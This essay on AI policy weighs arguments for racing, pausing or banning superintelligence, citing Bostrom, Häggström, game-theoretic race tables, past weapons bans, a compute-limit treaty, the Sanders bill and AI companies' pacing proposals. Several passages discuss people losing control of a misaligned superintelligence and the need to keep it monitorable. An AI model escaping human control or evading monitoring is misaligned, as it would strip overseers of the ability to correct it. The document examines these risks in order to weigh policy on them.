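Even someone who accepts the person-affecting view can object that existing people care about more than their own survival. Many want their children to have children, and want their language, music or religion to outlast them. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want to delay AI for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to hurry it for their grandparents' sake. But the wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out, because no equally strong wish opposes it.

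Giving that wish even a little weight changes the result. In the nine-year case, people alive today would live another 774 years on average. If they gave up a tenth of that for the sake of humanity's future, they could wait about 22 years, which would lower the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

### Who agreed to the operation?

A heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, but most of humanity would have no say in whether a company launched a superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's silence about consent shockingly elitist. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

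One reply is that the people harmed by a delay haven't consented to it either. A woman with terminal cancer might want the launch, and a majority that votes to wait takes away her only chance. This is a good reason not to require unanimity, since every option would fail that test, but it doesn't defeat Häggström's proposal to require a majority. Many people also think that exposing someone to a new danger is morally different from failing to rescue her from an existing one, and none of the models includes that difference. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI to slow down, so the need for consent is a real obstacle to a launch.

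Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of people who die. His simple model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Jones's model has the same feature. Hardly anyone would agree to the second plan, even though it guarantees that some people survive. Bostrom has answered that deliberately killing people differs from letting technology advance, and that the second plan has very unequal results. Both points are fair, but they show that the break-even calculation leaves out things he thinks matter.

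Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. Bostrom writes that his paper doesn't by itself support any policy, yet he also offers the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His defence is that philosophers often work out what one ethical view implies without endorsing it, and that the person-affecting view may be one part of a sensible mixture. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but Häggström is right that politicians and executives are more likely to remember the slogan than the qualifications.

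His argument is weaker when he guesses that ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He may be right, but he cites no survey, and a dying person might answer differently from a healthy one.

### Who would gain?

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs between people. If superintelligence gave everyone 20 more years, an 80-year-old with eight years left would break even at a 71% risk of catastrophe (1 − 8/28), and a 20-year-old with 60 years left at 25% (1 − 60/80). He argues that the old, the sick and the poor would generally benefit from an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off strengthens the case for speed. Jones similarly finds that poor people have more reason to accept the risk, because extra consumption would benefit them more.

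That argument requires the benefits to reach the poor. In Bostrom's models, everybody gets the longer life, and he says that which countries or people gain most is outside the paper's scope. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. The break-even risk would still be 77%, even though nine people in ten would face that risk for no gain.

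Growiec and Prettner point out that a few company heads or politicians will probably make the decision, and that such people may be unusually willing to take risks. The desire for fame and pressure from competitors can easily outweigh the caution one would expect of executives under Jones's model, in which the rich have the most to lose.

The models also assume that death is the worst result, though permanent tyranny or lasting servitude could be worse. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the break-even risk would halve, from 97% to 49% in Bostrom's main case and from 33% to 17% in the 60-year case. But a misaligned system might not kill everyone, which would make a given chance of misalignment easier to accept.

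### Which assumptions decide the answer?

If a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 more years and only existing people count, nearly every expert estimate of the risk is below the break-even level. Whether the danger is 5% or 50% then hardly matters to the choice between launching now and never launching. If AI brings mainly wealth, and extra wealth soon loses its value, the tolerable risk is a few per cent, which is in the middle of the experts' range. The decision then depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. If future generations count equally, even a small reduction in risk is worth decades of delay.

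The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mostly on the prospect of much longer life, which is also the benefit with the least evidence. No drug or treatment has yet come close to keeping a person's death rate at that of a 20-year-old.

The highest acceptable risk depends on the alternative as well as the benefits. Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing a launch today with no launch ever. If people could wait ten years and then launch a system that was certain to be safe, the highest risk worth taking today would be about 21%, even with 1,400 years at stake and no weight on future generations. If two years were enough to make it safe, the limit would be about 5%.

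## Could the world give up advanced AI, and at what price?

Giving up advanced AI today would differ from never having invented it, because the chips, the published research and the people who know how to use them would still exist. Relinquishment, which Bill Joy recommended in 2000, therefore requires many people who could build a technology to keep deciding not to, for as long as it remains dangerous.

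Knowledge can fade if nobody uses it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that bomb designers rely on judgement they pass on in person, so a long enough halt could partly uninvent the bomb. American engineers refurbishing a warhead in the 2000s found that they could no longer make Fogbank, one of its materials, because their predecessors had kept few records and many had retired. Relearning how took them years. AI companies might similarly lose know-how about training very large models during a long halt. But a finished model is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips could still run it decades later.

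### Why a country might continue while its rival stops

Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to stop developing advanced AI. Each would rather both stopped than both raced, because a race is expensive and frightening. But each would most like to be the only one with the technology, and would hate to be the only one without it. The table scores each result from 0, for human extinction, to 4, with country A's score first in each pair.

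| Country A | Country B | Advanced AI is safe | 30% chance that it kills everyone | It certainly kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Continues | Stops | 4, 1 | 2.8, 0.7 | 0, 0 |
| Stops | Continues | 1, 4 | 0.7, 2.8 | 0, 0 |
| Continues | Continues | 2, 2 | 1.4, 1.4 | 0, 0 |

If advanced AI is safe, A does better by continuing, whatever B does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if B stops, and 2 instead of 1 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and score 2, although each would score 3 if both stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it because each country gains by breaking its own.

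If both countries are certain that winning the race would kill everyone, neither has any reason to cheat. A country that cheats while the other stops lowers its own score from 3 to 0.

In the case in between, with a 30% chance of extinction, cheating is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. That is less than the 3 each side gets if both stop, so an agreement to stop can hold. But if B continues, A faces the same danger whatever it does, and scores 1.4 by continuing and only 0.7 by stopping. So two governments that both fear AI could still race because neither trusts the other to stop. Each needs good evidence of what the other is doing, which makes inspection the hardest part of any treaty.

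The scores are invented. With these scores, an agreement becomes stable once both sides put the risk above 25%. The table also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If B racing alone carried a 30% risk but a two-way race carried more than 65% because both sides cut corners, A would do better to stop even if B didn't.

Fear of a rival can also outweigh fear of the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two technology executives that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. If falling behind is as bad as extinction, a country that stops alone scores 0 instead of 0.7, and mistrust of its rivals gives it even more reason to continue.

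Restraint gets harder as the number of AI projects grows. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries. If each had a 1% chance of going ahead recklessly, the chance that at least one did would be about 52% (1 − 0.99⁷²). Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious party decides for everyone. However, few of those projects could afford the chips that the strongest models need, which is the main reason a treaty might work.

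### What earlier bans cost, and who cheated

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile germs as weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it and then expanded its own programme behind a civilian drug-research organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. Cheating was easy to hide because the same kind of tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not establish the cause until the 1990s, after President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

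Biological weapons are Joy's best example of relinquishment, but the countries that obeyed the treaty gave up little. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed it. The Soviet Union violated the treaty for about two decades.

Editing a human embryo so that its descendants inherit the change takes a skilled team and a fertility clinic, but it is easy to hide. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with such an embryo and that none explicitly allowed it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui had done it anyway in 2018. The world found out soon after the birth, largely because he had planned to publicise it, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Restraint has required little sacrifice, since most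 couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by testing embryos instead. In 2025 several American start-ups said they were working towards edited babies, so that restraint may soon come under pressure from investors who want a return.

Mirror life would consist of cells built from mirror images of the molecules in every known organism. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They called on researchers not to create them unless new evidence showed that they were safe. As with AI, some of the people giving the warning had been working towards the technology themselves. But they thought it would take at least a decade to build a mirror cell, and no company's income depended on it. They would still allow mirror-image molecules to be used in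 drugs, which would preserve most of the foreseeable profit.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case because governments badly wanted them. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, so they could agree to limit missiles without trusting each other. But they could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake or agree on inspections. Their treaty of 1963 therefore banned tests only in the air, under water and in space, and testing continued underground for decades. Iraq later ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites that inspectors visited. The world now has about 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 in 1986. That is a large achievement, but the world is nowhere near giving them up. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

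| What people agreed to give up | Could others detect cheating? | Money forgone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Rarely | Little | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Gene-edited babies | Rarely before a birth | Little so far | One well-known violation |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody has had to try | Little | Too early to tell |
| Nuclear weapons above agreed limits | Yes for missiles, poorly for small underground tests | None, since limits save money | Far fewer weapons, but nine countries still have them |
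| Advanced AI | Yes for large training runs, rarely for research | Enormous | No agreement yet |

The strongest AI models need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could find about as easily as missile silos, but an idea for a better algorithm is as easy to hide as a flask of anthrax. The money at stake in AI also has no parallel in the other cases. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November.

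### A treaty that counts chips

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement did not include a way to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement to fill that gap. The United States and China would lead it and eventually bring in or restrain everyone else.

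Their draft would prohibit training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller training runs unrestricted. The upper limit is a thousandth of the cap that Anthony Aguirre proposed. Some 2025 models had already exceeded it, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the limit.

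To check this, the coalition would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and spies, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of recent years, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations, since each can do roughly 10¹⁵ a second in practice.

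That margin disappears if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. After four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could match a currently forbidden training run in about nine days. Eventually home computers would be enough. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

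They are unusually open about the drawbacks. The agreement would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the American lead. It would also risk exposing secrets to inspectors, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that a government could abuse. It might have to last for decades. If a country refused to comply, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its AI work by unspecified means.

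The chip controls are the most convincing part, because they resemble arms control that has worked. The research ban is much less convincing, for the reason the Soviet programme illustrates. The draft may also be going out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is far more intrusive. Claude is doing a growing share of Anthropic's research, which suggests that this point may be close.

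### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would put part of this into American law. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty.

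The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both parts of the definition are hard to apply. Software already outperforms people at many mental tasks, so someone would have to decide how many are enough to qualify as superintelligence. And letting a system try to destroy humanity would not be a safe way to test whether it can.

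Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Their support matters because they know the technology and would lose work if the bill passed, but a few endorsements don't show what most of their colleagues think.

Sanders's bill would apply only in the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The bill could still be a step towards a treaty, since a country that already restrains its own companies has less to lose by signing one and may find it easier to persuade others to sign.

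Its political chances have improved slightly since October. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency. He said the experts' fears might be misplaced but that he would "rather be safe than sorry".

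Sanders also claimed support from local votes on data centres. Giella, in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, says 46 of 47 measures restricting them passed in November. Landes counts about 33 restrictive measures passed out of roughly 45, and says voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. On either count, votes about such local concerns are weak evidence of how people view superintelligence.

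### Slowing down instead of stopping

Dario Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners first called for one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By September 2026 he had come to support slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that researchers can learn a lot from current models and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

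On 30 November he added a plan for legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists its main points. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model as well as before selling it. Regulators could block models that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a new model help build its successor autonomously.

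Anthropic has started with smaller steps. It has postponed training its next model, though UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continues. It has also promised that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable successors. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) expresses dismay at how little this is, comparing the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

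Häggström supposes that the dangerous part of the process takes six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days, as in the voluntary promise, add up to only 12 weeks. But six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the proposed law, add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei said he wanted. The time gained would really be less, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. So Häggström's criticism is fair when applied to the voluntary promise, but less fair when applied to the law.

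OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, starting with evidence that people could still monitor the system. The company suggests defining thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity is easy to calculate but a doubtful guide to danger, because two models that predict text equally well can become very different agents through further training.

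OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. It also says that its pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models to work on safety, set it back against competitors. Companies face the same problem as the two countries in the table, except that a government could make them all stop together. A law would therefore help cautious companies most, which is a good reason to take their requests for one seriously. The law might also help the largest companies if smaller rivals could not afford the evaluators.

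Some critics oppose even a slower race. Casar answered Amodei by repeating that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei hopes that good practice at one leading company will spread to the others, which he calls a race to the top. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to be that leading company, which draws others into the same race.

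### Changing the order of inventions

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first, without permanently banning anything. Suppose software that can design a deadly virus will exist in 2032, and a vaccine system fast enough to stop an outbreak will exist in 2035. If each unprotected year carries a 2% chance of an attack, the risk over the three-year gap is about 6%. Delaying the virus software by two years and speeding up the vaccine system by one would close the gap, and the world would still have both by 2034.

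Rendall and colleagues think steering AI in this way may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. They particularly favour sharing alignment research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Similarly, no government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. In a reversal of the unilateralist's curse, one country that solved alignment could protect everyone by publishing the answer.

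Protective work is hard to tell from dangerous work. The ability to find flaws in a bank's software helps both to repair them and to exploit them. Training models on human ratings began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, which brought more money into the AI race.

Scher and colleagues add that defence may sometimes be too slow or impossible. Even if AI could eventually secure every important computer, attackers might have capable systems before defenders had finished. A superintelligence might also invent many new kinds of weapon, and defence would fail if even one of them couldn't be countered. This is a strong argument against relying on protective technology alone, but not against speeding up work on masks, vaccines and software repairs while governments negotiate about the rest.

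### The case for carrying on

Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. An authoritarian government with obedient superintelligence might never fall. If a halt made such a government much more likely, people who fear losing control of their future would have reason to oppose the halt.

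The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in 2024, recommending that the United States race to stay ahead and then use part of its lead to work on safety. A one-year lead would let it stop for six months to fix a problem, which it couldn't do if it were level with its rival.

Rendall and colleagues answer that America could lose the race, that people could lose control of AI, and that racing could cause a war, for instance by pushing governments to automate nuclear decisions or by making them fear that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They also doubt that the winner would use its lead as Aschenbrenner hoped. His plan requires that China accept defeat without attacking first and that the American government care about alignment. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home.

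They also argue that China does not yet seem to be racing towards superintelligence, and that the story of a race comes mostly from Americans, some of whom profit from it and who could make it true by repeating it. This argument deserves some weight, but it rests largely on China's public behaviour, and the Soviet Union's public behaviour gave little hint of Biopreparat. Their paper gives good reasons not to start a race and weaker reasons to think that China would stop if America did. Better evidence could come from contact between the governments, and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

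Enforcement is a serious drawback even if China cooperates. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could visit any university or company with $600,000 worth of chips and question scientists about their ideas. If they didn't police research, they would have to monitor smaller computers every year, because new methods would reduce the computing power needed for advanced AI. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is a greater threat to freedom, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That may convince someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is 50 years away would expect decades of surveillance with little benefit.

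A ban could also make the remaining research more dangerous. Outsiders learned about the attack on Hugging Face because the company announced it and OpenAI let investigators in. A secret government laboratory would be unlikely to do either. The draft treaty also lets countries keep their chips at monitored sites, so a country that walked out could begin a huge training run quickly, leaving others little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that left might need ten years or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI they use now.

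A halt would also delay benefits. The draft treaty keeps narrow AI and existing chatbots, so the loss would mainly be whatever stronger general systems would have achieved, including any lives they would have saved. The size of that loss depends on how long the halt lasts, and the conditions for ending it are demanding. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a track record of several years of solving alignment problems, and for wide agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. But anyone who fully accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that there is no second attempt at alignment could reject every such record as insufficient, so a halt meant to be temporary might never end.
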